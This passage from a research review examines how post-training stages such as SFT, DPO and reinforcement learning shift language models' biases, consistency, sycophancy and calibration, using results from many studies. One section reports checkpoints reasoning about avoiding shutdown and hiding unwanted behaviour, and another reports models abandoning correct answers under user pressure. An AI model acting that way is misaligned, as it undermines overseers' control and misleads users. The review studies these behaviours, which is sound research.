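| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| T5-11B | Flan | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The averages depend heavily on the base model and hardly at all on the data. However, these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less compute than full tuning. The original, fully tuned models scored 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for Flan-T5, so the gap between the base models doesn't hold for every tuning method. Across all the biases, the average over seeds correlated with the original model's scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

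When only the seed changed, framing scores differed by up to 0.35. One of OLMo-7B's status quo scores, which measure a preference for leaving things as they are, changed sign, from −0.53 to 0.27. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 each offer essentially one run per stage, so a change of 0.3 between two of their released checkpoints on this benchmark could be due to chance.

Tuning can strengthen a bias even if its direction comes from pretraining. Suppose a base model's log-odds of choosing a certain prize are 0 with neutral wording and 0.2 with biasing wording. The biasing wording then raises its choice rate from 50 to 55 per cent, a bias score of 0.05. If tuning multiplies both log-odds by ten, the same wording raises the rate from 50 to 88 per cent, a score of 0.38. Teaching a model to attend to the options instead of their positions could have a similar effect. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish the underlying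 tendency, which they call a latent bias, from the observed bias. They infer the latent bias from how tuned models group together and don't measure it directly in the base models, so base Mistral's jump after a few examples remains the most direct evidence for it.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge and colleagues extended this work to recent models and later training stages. They tested 20 models: seven they class as frontier models, seven smaller open ones from the Qwen and OLMo families, and six intermediate OLMo 3 checkpoints. They also gave the same questions, all based on three pairs of gambles, to 360 people in the United States.

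| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair of options appears as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three different instructions about explanation. Some questions state the odds, while others show 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and leave the model to infer the odds. This gives 324 questions per model.

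The frontier models fell into two groups that each made similar choices internally: reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choice rates correlated at more than 0.8 within each group and typically at about 0.6 or less between the groups. The reasoning models' choice rates also correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a risk-neutral agent, which always picks the option with the higher average payoff, while the conversational models' correlations with that agent stayed below 0.5. The smaller open models split in much the same way.

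Reasoning models barely responded to the order of the options, whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses, or whether the prompt asked for an explanation, while conversational models responded strongly to all three. For most models, asking for one sentence of explanation brought choices closer to the risk-neutral agent's, and asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back.

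To Ge and colleagues' surprise, people had much higher frame consistency than the conversational models. The scoring formula may explain this, because it gives a full score for taking sure gains and gambling over losses, but also for splitting choices evenly, and the fitted human choices between losses with stated odds were close to random. Position bias also lowers frame consistency, so the conversational models' low scores may partly reflect their order effects.

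Replacing stated odds with payoff histories made every frontier model behave less like the risk-neutral agent. The change was small or moderate for the frontier reasoning models and large for the frontier conversational ones. Nearly all the smaller Qwen and OLMo models, including those that reason, changed a lot. A short history can favour a different option from the stated odds, so not all of the change is a failure to recognise the same choice in a different format. In pair 1, the true averages differ by $0.36. With 20 payoffs per option, the difference between the observed averages has a standard error of about $15, so the history will favour the wrong option almost half the time.

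Ge and colleagues resampled the models' answers to check that the split between the two groups is not due to sampling noise. This doesn't test whether the split depends on the choice of gambles, and there were only three pairs. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the groups. Their open-model comparisons support this only weakly, because the models differ both in their training and in whether they write out their reasoning during the test.

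### Why a risk-neutral agent is the wrong standard

Closeness to the risk-neutral agent doesn't measure coherence. An agent whose utility for a gain of x dollars is −e^(−x/10), with losses as negative x, is extremely cautious, but it always maximises the expected value of a single utility function. It picks option B in all six questions with stated odds, because B always has the smaller possible loss or the safer gain. The risk-neutral agent picks A, A and B for gains and B, B and A for losses, so the two agree on only three of the six. The cautious agent's frame consistency is 0 on every pair.

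Matching the risk-neutral agent also does not show that a model has coherent preferences in general. A model can get all six questions right by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, a skill that training on mathematics rewards. The same model could still have no stable ranking of a clinic, a park and a library.

### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues report how well a model based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, fits each training checkpoint. The model has four parameters: one for attitude to risk, one for distortion of probabilities, one for how firm choices between gains are, and one for how firm choices between losses are. Ge and colleagues measure fit as the correlation between the model's predictions and the checkpoint's choice rates.

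| Checkpoint | Fit with stated odds | Fit with payoff histories |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think SFT | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 7B Think DPO | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 7B Think final | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32B Think SFT | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 32B Think DPO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 32B Think final | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 7B Instruct SFT | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 7B Instruct DPO | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 7B Instruct final | 0.73 | 0.44 |

A fit of 1.00 is some evidence of invariance, because the four parameters don't include the order of the options or the request for an explanation. If these had much effect on the Think models' choices between gambles with stated odds, the fit would be worse. A low fit is harder to interpret, because it could come from order effects, random choices or a consistent rule that prospect theory doesn't cover.

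Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning and suggest that SFT is the main source of the difference between the Think and Instruct models. Their figures support the lack of a systematic effect for reinforcement learning, after which the fit rises in two comparisons, falls in two and stays at 1.00 in two. For DPO, the conclusion is too strong, because the fit rises in all four comparisons where it was previously below 1.00, including a large rise from 0.61 to 0.96 in 7B Think with payoff histories. With stated odds, the Think models couldn't show an improvement because their fit was already 1.00 after SFT.

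Sharpening probably doesn't explain the jump in 7B Think. The mean squared error of the fit fell from 0.097 after SFT to 0.015 after DPO. If the fit has no systematic error, the mean squared error equals (1 − r²) times the variance of the choice rates, where r is the correlation. On that assumption, the standard deviation of the choice rates was about 0.39 after SFT and 0.44 after DPO, out of a maximum of 0.5. So the model was already choosing firmly after SFT, and after DPO its choices also followed a simple pattern. DPO may have taught the model to calculate averages from a list of payoffs more reliably, which would improve its skill more than the coherence of its preferences. The much smaller rise in 32B Think, from 0.95 to 0.99, is consistent with this, since a larger model may already have had the skill.

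The case for SFT is also incomplete. Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the drop in fit with stated odds from 1.00 to 0.80 happened during a second round of SFT. That round taught the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, which may explain the drop. Ge and colleagues also didn't test the base model, so nobody can tell how much the first round contributed.

The fitted parameters reveal little about attitudes to risk. The final 7B Think model has a risk parameter of 1.33, which suggests risk seeking, and GPT-5.1 has one of 0.87, which suggests caution. But combined with their probability parameters, both predict the same choices on all three pairs. Three pairs can't determine four parameters, so a change in one parameter after a training stage may not reflect a change in the model's preferences.

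### Giving in to the user

A user's disagreement can also change a model's answer without adding any information. Blank and colleagues' test of sycophancy is in effect an invariance test. They ask 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study gets right, and then the user objects. "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so the answer should stay the same. "An expert in this field says that answer is definitely wrong" contains some, but abandoning a correct answer is still a mistake. OLMo 3 7B Instruct became much more likely to make this mistake after DPO.

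The main results use 11 objections that don't propose another answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a wrong option, such as "No, the answer is C." The table shows how often each checkpoint gave up its correct answer.

| Checkpoint | Objection names no answer | Objection names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
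| OLMo 3 7B Instruct final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

The increase at OLMo 3's DPO stage disappears when the user names a wrong answer, because the SFT checkpoint already gives in almost every time. A researcher who used only these objections would conclude that SFT or something before it, and not DPO, was responsible. The order of the three checkpoints also reverses with the choice of objections, although Blank and colleagues say this choice doesn't affect their results because they compare models with each other and the ranking mostly stays the same.

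The effect would have been hard to predict from the preference data. Among OLMo 3's 260,000 DPO pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and none of these rewarded giving in wrongly. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stated position about as often as rejected ones did (5.9 and 6.4 per cent of cases). When the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on the chosen answers alone, the rate rose to 21.3 per cent. Six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected answers raised it to between 32 and 45 per cent, which means that much of the effect comes from the contrast between the two models that wrote the answers. Searching a preference dataset for examples of inconsistency therefore cannot replace testing the checkpoint.

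### Tone during reinforcement learning

Most lineages offer only a few checkpoints, which can hide changes within a stage. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think, including 13 from the middle of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers to 76 tasks contained reasoning about, for example, how to avoid shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of answers after SFT and 38 per cent after DPO. It peaked at 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning and ended at 12 per cent. Testing only the SFT and final checkpoints would have shown only a decline.

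To check whether the tone of the tasks explained this, they labelled each one by whether it used harmful language, served a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together these features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The effect of harmful language, for tasks with neither of the other features, ranged from −0.030 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed sign several times. There is no sign that the model grew steadily more or less sensitive to tone. (Alparslan and colleagues report some of these effects as highly significant, but differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between groups of about 40 tasks would normally be far too small to detect.)

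This is weak evidence about frame consistency, because the harmful and neutral tasks describe different situations, and a model may respond differently because the situations call for it. Testing invariance would require writing each task in both tones and comparing the answers at every checkpoint.

Alparslan and colleagues also used a statistical method to remove the part of the scores that predicts harmful language, and the decline remained. The average score at each of the 16 checkpoints stayed the same to three decimal places. A method that subtracts the averages first and restores them afterwards would always leave them unchanged, so if they used one, the check may have had only one possible result.

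### More reasoning, similar bias

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did not find that longer reasoning makes choices more invariant, though the consistency of reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study might suggest that it does. Seven models, with reasoning limits from 0 to 8,192 tokens, made 30 management decisions. Five decisions tested each of six biases, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). The decisions came from the benchmark that supplied most of the 32 biases in the data-swapping experiment.

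Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. The average size of their bias was 0.031 higher (95 per cent interval −0.010 to 0.074). None of the models reliably became less biased as they reasoned for longer.

The limits did not reliably determine how much the models reasoned, though. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded theirs. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens as the limit rose, and it averaged at most 620. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. Researchers who vary reasoning length should record the tokens actually used.

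The two studies probably got different results because they used different kinds of questions. A model can choose between two gambles by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, which gives the same answer whatever order the gambles appear in. Management decisions have no such calculation, so the model's reasoning can start from the irrelevant detail and build on it. If this is right, reasoning makes answers consistent when there is a procedure to follow, and training on mathematics should improve consistency mainly on such problems.

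Kraishan's framing results also ran opposite to the human bias in all seven models, with scores averaging −0.34. After SFT, OLMo-7B had scored around 0.5 on framing questions from the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning may have pushed models past neutral, but the models, scoring formula and questions also differ between the two studies. Giving these questions to each OLMo 3 checkpoint would test the idea. If preference tuning is responsible, the score should fall at the DPO stage by more than it varies between seeds.

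## Measuring calibration before and after post-training

Unlike choices between outcomes, factual questions have right answers, so they can show whether the extra confidence that a training stage adds is justified.

### Calibration error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is 20 points too high. Confidence usually varies between answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gaps:

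ECE = Σ ( n_b / N ) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. This is the expected calibration error. If the same model also gives 100 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 57 right, its ECE is the average of 20 and 3, or 11.5 points.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent has an ECE of zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) discusses two other measures. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average it is lowest when each confidence equals the true chance of being right. AUROC is the chance that a random right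 answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model that always reports 70 per cent gets 0.5, the same as guessing. But AUROC can't detect overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that is 99 per cent sure of its right answers and 98 per cent sure of its wrong ones gets a perfect score of 1.

### Kinds of confidence

Token-level confidence is the probability that a model gives to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Sampled-answer confidence suits open questions. The researcher asks the same question perhaps 50 times, groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and calculates the largest group's share of all the answers. Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In a related method, P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed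 answer and measures the probability that the model calls it true.

A training stage can change verbalised, token-level and sampled-answer confidence separately. SFT on answers that contain phrases like "I'm about 60 per cent sure" could change verbalised confidence without changing how often the model repeats an answer. A model that reasons before answering may have high token-level confidence, because its reasoning already determines the final letter, but low sampled-answer confidence, because its reasoning can lead to a different letter in each sample.

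### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Researchers have known for several years that post-training can damage calibration. The standard references are Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which compared the model before and after post-training. Later papers cite them for the view that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF makes their calibration worse. Few developers still report calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, and found none.

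*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the current explanation, which starts from the pretraining loss. For the 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 70 right, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.76 if each question has only two possible answers. Lowering the confidence to 70 per cent on all of them would reduce the loss to 0.61. The model wouldn't need to learn any new facts to do this, so training is likely to produce the change.

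Calibration is harder to explain for open-ended answers, because a model can say "Paris" in many ways and the loss applies to one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over the meanings of its answers if and only if its loss can't be reduced by remapping its confidence, for example by changing every 90 per cent to 70 per cent. They then assume that pretraining finds any such correction that is easy to learn. To make "Paris" less likely, the model must adjust the probability of every sentence that means "Paris", starting with the first word. This is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it doesn't need to identify the right answer. The paper proves only weaker versions of these later steps, so the full argument relies partly on experiments.

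The theory predicts that models will be calibrated after pretraining and SFT, which use the same loss, provided the test questions resemble the training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out. It also predicts poorer calibration when a model reasons before answering, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its answer at the start.

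### Tests across families and stages

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics and general knowledge questions, and the researchers measured sampled-answer confidence from 50 answers per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

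Reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, making them underconfident. On school-level mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality of the samples. If an answer appears in 60 per cent of samples and is right 98 per cent of the time, confidence is 38 percentage points too low. This is another reason to hold reasoning constant when comparing training stages.

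As a further check, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. When the add-on predicted well, the model was well calibrated. The add-on mostly failed when the model reasoned before answering, as the theory predicts.

The most direct evidence about how each training stage affects calibration comes from Mistral 7B and the Zephyr project's SFT and DPO checkpoints of it. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that DPO caused the miscalibration, at least in this run.

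Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3 8B through RLVR as well. They asked the model about 22,000 factual questions, many about obscure people and places, and counted the wrong answers in which its average confidence per token was at least 95 per cent. The count rose at SFT, at DPO and again at RLVR. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes more confident errors if it becomes confident more often, so this alone doesn't prove miscalibration. But confident right answers increased more slowly, so the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose at every stage. The paper's tables give conflicting counts for the same Llama base model, so the results support only the direction of these changes, not their size.

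Oddly, by the same count, Zephyr's confident errors almost disappeared after SFT. The SFT model answered in sentences of around ten tokens instead of three, and ordinary uncertainty about words like "official" lowered its average confidence. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each checkpoint spread its probability over possible first tokens, and found that the spread narrowed at every stage in both lineages. This measure is also flawed, because a model that starts every answer with "The" will have a narrow spread whether or not it can answer the question. Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning avoids both problems.

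In the two studies, SFT left calibration fairly intact in Zephyr but increased confident errors in Tülu 3. This may be because Tülu 3's SFT data contained few questions about obscure facts, so training on it did little to correct overconfidence about them.

### Losses that reward certainty

When training data split 70/30 between two answers, cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, but DPO pushes the probabilities much further apart. Suppose judges prefer answer X to answer Y 70 per cent of the time and the starting model gives the two equal probability. At DPO's optimum, the odds of X over Y are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is about 4,800 to 1, so the model would write X rather than Y more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse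 and argue that it spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

If the data contain only one verdict on each pair, the loss has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model for ten passes over the same preference data, its ECE kept rising and its accuracy fell. A version of DPO that stopped rewarding the gap beyond a certain size did less damage with the same data.

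Training with a right-or-wrong reward also favours certainty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with such a reward and tested it on problems from AIME, an American competition. Average confidence rose from about 88 to over 98 per cent. They measured calibration error only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, because ordinary ECE can fall just because a model gets more answers right. By this measure, the error rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points.

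Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) provide an example of the problem with ordinary ECE in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained the same Qwen3 models with either SFT or RLVR on 500 examples. The table shows the smallest model's results on a common-sense test. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it is overconfident in every bin.

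| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 67.5% | 29.9 | 97% |
| After SFT | 68.6% | 7.4 | 76% |
| After RLVR | 73.7% | 24.4 | 98% |

After RLVR, ECE fell by 5.5 points because the model became more accurate; it was no less confident than before. Any report of ECE at two stages should therefore include accuracy and average confidence at both.

The SFT result needs a caveat because Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model to produce only the correct letter, which is very different from SFT on conversations. They also call the starting models "base", but these appear to be Qwen's finished releases, so the SFT was probably correcting overconfidence from earlier post-training. Unlike the SFT models, the RLVR models reasoned before choosing. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the final letter only repeats the decision reached in the reasoning, so its probability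 is close to 1 however uncertain the reasoning was. For the same reason, a label probability measured after written reasoning is a poor measure of how strong a preference is.

### Tuned models with and without the chat format

Most tests of tuned models use the chat format, which might itself cause the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six pairs of base and tuned models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and gave the tuned models the questions both as plain text and in a chat template. The table shows the ECE averaged over the six pairs.

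| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each letter | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| P(True) | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Stated in words ("high", "low") | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

On letter probabilities, tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error and the template added another 2.7. So tuned models are worse calibrated even without the template, and most of the increase comes from changes to the weights. The split varies a lot between models, however. The template accounts for about half of the increase in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B.

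The rows aren't directly comparable, because the four letter probabilities add up to 100 per cent, whereas in the other tests the model scores each option separately and can give all four 90 per cent. Still, base models are clearly bad at stating their confidence as a percentage, even though the probabilities they assign to answers are well calibrated.

The study also found that tuned models report higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. When the same answer was placed in the assistant's turn instead of the user's message, the models' average confidence that it was right was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure. The answer is equally likely to be right in both places, so this is a failure of invariance as well as calibration. Moving the answer to the user's message improves calibration without any training. A comparison of stages should put the answer in the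 same turn for every tuned checkpoint.

### Paraphrase in Llama 2

A model can also seem certain because it was given only one wording of a question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its RLHF-trained chat version. They sampled twelve answers to each of 2,000 questions, either all to one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and used the variation among the answers to predict whether the model was right. They call the score calibration, but it is AUROC (here multiplied by 100).

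| Model and question set | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but added about five points for the chat model. The chat model often gave consistent answers to one wording and different answers to another, so its consistency on a single wording overstated its confidence in the answer.

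Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers came from changes in wording, and this share was higher for the chat model in every comparison. With two paraphrases, it was 38.0 per cent for the chat model and 34.0 for the base model on TriviaQA, and 32.1 and 25.5 on Natural Questions. Sharpening could explain much of this difference. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a tiny constant, which sets the share to 50 per cent whenever all twelve answers are identical. A model whose answers vary a little at random, but don't depend on wording, should get about 17 per cent with two paraphrases. So if the researchers averaged the share over questions, a model that always gives the same answer would look more sensitive to wording than one whose answers vary at random. With six paraphrases, both figures are 50 per cent and the distortion disappears. The gap between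 the chat and base models shrinks to 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on Natural Questions. The AUROC results are therefore better evidence that the chat model is more sensitive to paraphrase.

### Repairing calibration

If the objective causes the damage, further training with a different objective should be able to undo it. Xiao and colleagues took four models that had been through DPO or RLHF and trained them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using cross-entropy loss on the right answer. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, but its basic form is ordinary SFT, and adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B.

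| Version | ECE, similar questions | ECE, different benchmark | Accuracy, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 19.5 | 12.1 | 62.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3 | 6.8 | 62.3% |
| SFT on answers | 2.4 | 6.9 | 64.1% |
| SFT on questions and answers, with an ECE penalty | 9.0 | 8.1 | 83.4% |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits (the scores behind its probabilities) by one number, chosen to reduce calibration error. It doesn't change the model's answers and can only undo uniform sharpening. On similar questions, it removed less than half of the error, which suggests that DPO had done more to Tülu 3 than sharpen its probabilities uniformly. On the different benchmark, it worked as well as retraining.

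In the last row the model became far more accurate but was less well calibrated than after SFT on answers alone. Xiao and colleagues explain this with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy that current methods could achieve with perfect calibration. If that threshold were 60 per cent, a model below it would be in the calibratable regime and could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while a model above it would be in the non-calibratable regime and would have to give up some accuracy to get there. The threshold reflects current methods rather than a fundamental limit, since a model that is always right and always certain is perfectly calibrated. Nobody can yet calculate the threshold for a real model, so the idea is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. Xiao and colleagues did observe the trade-off when they trained only on the ECE penalty, as the model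 ended up guessing, with near-zero ECE and 25 per cent accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. *Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives its reward as correctness minus a scoring penalty. With the Brier score as the penalty, this is

reward = c − (q − c)²,

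where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 70 per cent earns 0.49 on average, 90 per cent earns 0.45 and 100 per cent earns 0.40. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, all three earn 0.70, so the model has no reason to state its confidence accurately. RLCR still encourages accuracy, because an honest model with a chance p of being right earns p² on average.

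In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR improved calibration but produced a less accurate model than plain RLVR. They argue that when a model is overconfident, training for accuracy and training for calibration push the same weights in opposite directions. Their alternative rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and separately rewards the stated confidence for matching how often the model gets that question right. On five mathematics benchmarks, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 43.5 to 12.8 points and kept the accuracy of plain RLVR.

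The results of calibration-aware reinforcement learning also depend on the starting checkpoint. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that SFT designed to calibrate stated confidence lowered ECE from 34.4 to 14.2 points, while RLVR alone left the model miscalibrated. Five calibration-aware reinforcement learning methods, including Ma and colleagues', all gave better average results when they started from the SFT checkpoint. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the SFT cut ECE from 46.9 to 25.5 but also lowered AUROC from 65.7 to 61.2. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

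These repairs include SFT and reinforcement learning, the same kinds of training that left other models overconfident. Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning harms calibration should therefore specify the reward.

### More decisive and worse calibrated

Sharpening can raise measured decisiveness while harming calibration. Suppose a checkpoint is perfectly calibrated on two-option factual questions, with 60 per cent confidence on the harder half and 80 per cent on the easier half. Suppose the next training stage then triples all its log-odds. Firmness is again 100 times the average of |2p − 1|.

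| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on harder questions | 60% | 77% |
| Confidence on easier questions | 80% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 18 |
| Firmness | 40 | 76 |

The model gives the same answers as before, so its accuracy is unchanged. If the stage also triples the log-odds of its choices between clinics and parks, μ-decisiveness rises but the ranking stays the same. Researchers would report a more decisive model if they had only the preference data, and a worse calibrated one if they had only the factual data.

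Sharpening can improve calibration when a model starts out underconfident. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B to favour the answers it was already more confident in. On easy science questions, the model began with 97 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 16.1. Only 3 per cent of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 of those points, and the rest came from underconfidence. Reinforcement learning with a reward model cut the ECE to 5.1, while DPO on the same kind of self-generated preferences raised it to 18.8. Accuracy barely changed in either case. On mathematics problems, the effects on calibration were mostly small and went in both directions.

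Factual questions can therefore serve as a control for preference tests. The researcher adds two-option factual questions in the same format as the forced choices and estimates how much each training stage multiplied the log-odds in each set. If the multiplier is about 3 for both, general sharpening is enough to explain the firmer preferences. If it is 3 for preferences and 1 for facts, the stage changed preferences specifically. The comparison works best when factual accuracy stays about the same, because a model that has learned new facts should be more confident. None of the calibration studies described here also measured choices between outcomes, so nobody has yet applied this control to a published lineage.

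## Training a model to be more or less coherent

The training method and the data both change from one released checkpoint to the next. Experiments that control the data can separate their effects. They show that training a model to predict chosen text can make its choices more or less coherent, depending on the text and the starting checkpoint.

### Removing contradictions from the data

An early approach cleaned up the comparisons a model learns from. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge which of two summaries is better. They first flipped 10 per cent of the human verdicts at random to imitate careless annotation. To repair the data, they scored each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. They ranked the summaries by score and generated new pairs from the ranking, so the new pairs can't form a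 cycle.

The table shows how often the model's verdicts on five summaries were free of cycles, which would happen 12 per cent of the time with random verdicts. It also shows how often a verdict stayed the same when the order changed, and how often it reversed, as it should, when the question was negated.

| Training data | No cycle among five | Same in both orders | Reverses under negation |
|---|---|---|---|
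| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, plus negated questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the gain in the first two columns came from training on the noisy comparisons, even though they included contradictions. Repairing the comparisons added about three points to each column, and some of that may be because the repaired set was twice as large. Scores on negation improved only when the training data contained negated questions, which a model that had learned to answer from a single ranking would not have needed.

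### Teaching a model to act on its beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to teach the whole step from belief to choice. They used six small tuned checkpoints, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5. (They call the untouched versions "base", but all six had already been through post-training.)

The cases come from 20 datasets on subjects such as loan defaults and machine failures. In one case, a student has passed none of nine first-year courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If the probability of dropping out is p, the expected cost is 100(1 − p) with support and 1,000p without it. Offering support is therefore better when p is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent.

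The researchers first ask the model for the probability five times, without mentioning payoffs, and average the answers. In a fresh conversation, they give it the same evidence with the payoffs and ask for both a probability and a choice. The model misapplies the utilities if its choice isn't the best one given the probability it just stated. The payoffs contain no evidence about the student, so the model distorts its belief if they change the probability it reports.

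Some movement in the stated probability is just sampling noise. Yamin and colleagues estimate the average gap that noise alone would produce and report

excess distortion = √( measured gap² − noise gap² ),

or zero if the noise gap is larger. Comparisons of training stages could use the same correction.

The researchers trained the model on decision problems, each paired with the probability the model had given earlier and the choice that probability implies. They never used the true outcome, so the model was learning to be consistent with itself rather than to forecast better. One version answered directly, and another wrote out the calculation before answering.

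Each problem came in eight wordings from four classes: protective measures, bets and trades, choices between sure and uncertain payments, and abstract cost ratios. Every training run left out two wordings. In half the runs, those two made up a whole class, and in the other half, the model still saw a related wording during training.

Before training, between a quarter and a half of the direct answers contradicted the model's stated belief, compared with the half expected by chance. SFT on direct answers lowered the error for every model on every group of questions. The improvement carried over almost fully to new subjects, but much less to new wordings. When a whole class was missing from training, the error stayed between 0.16 and 0.43.

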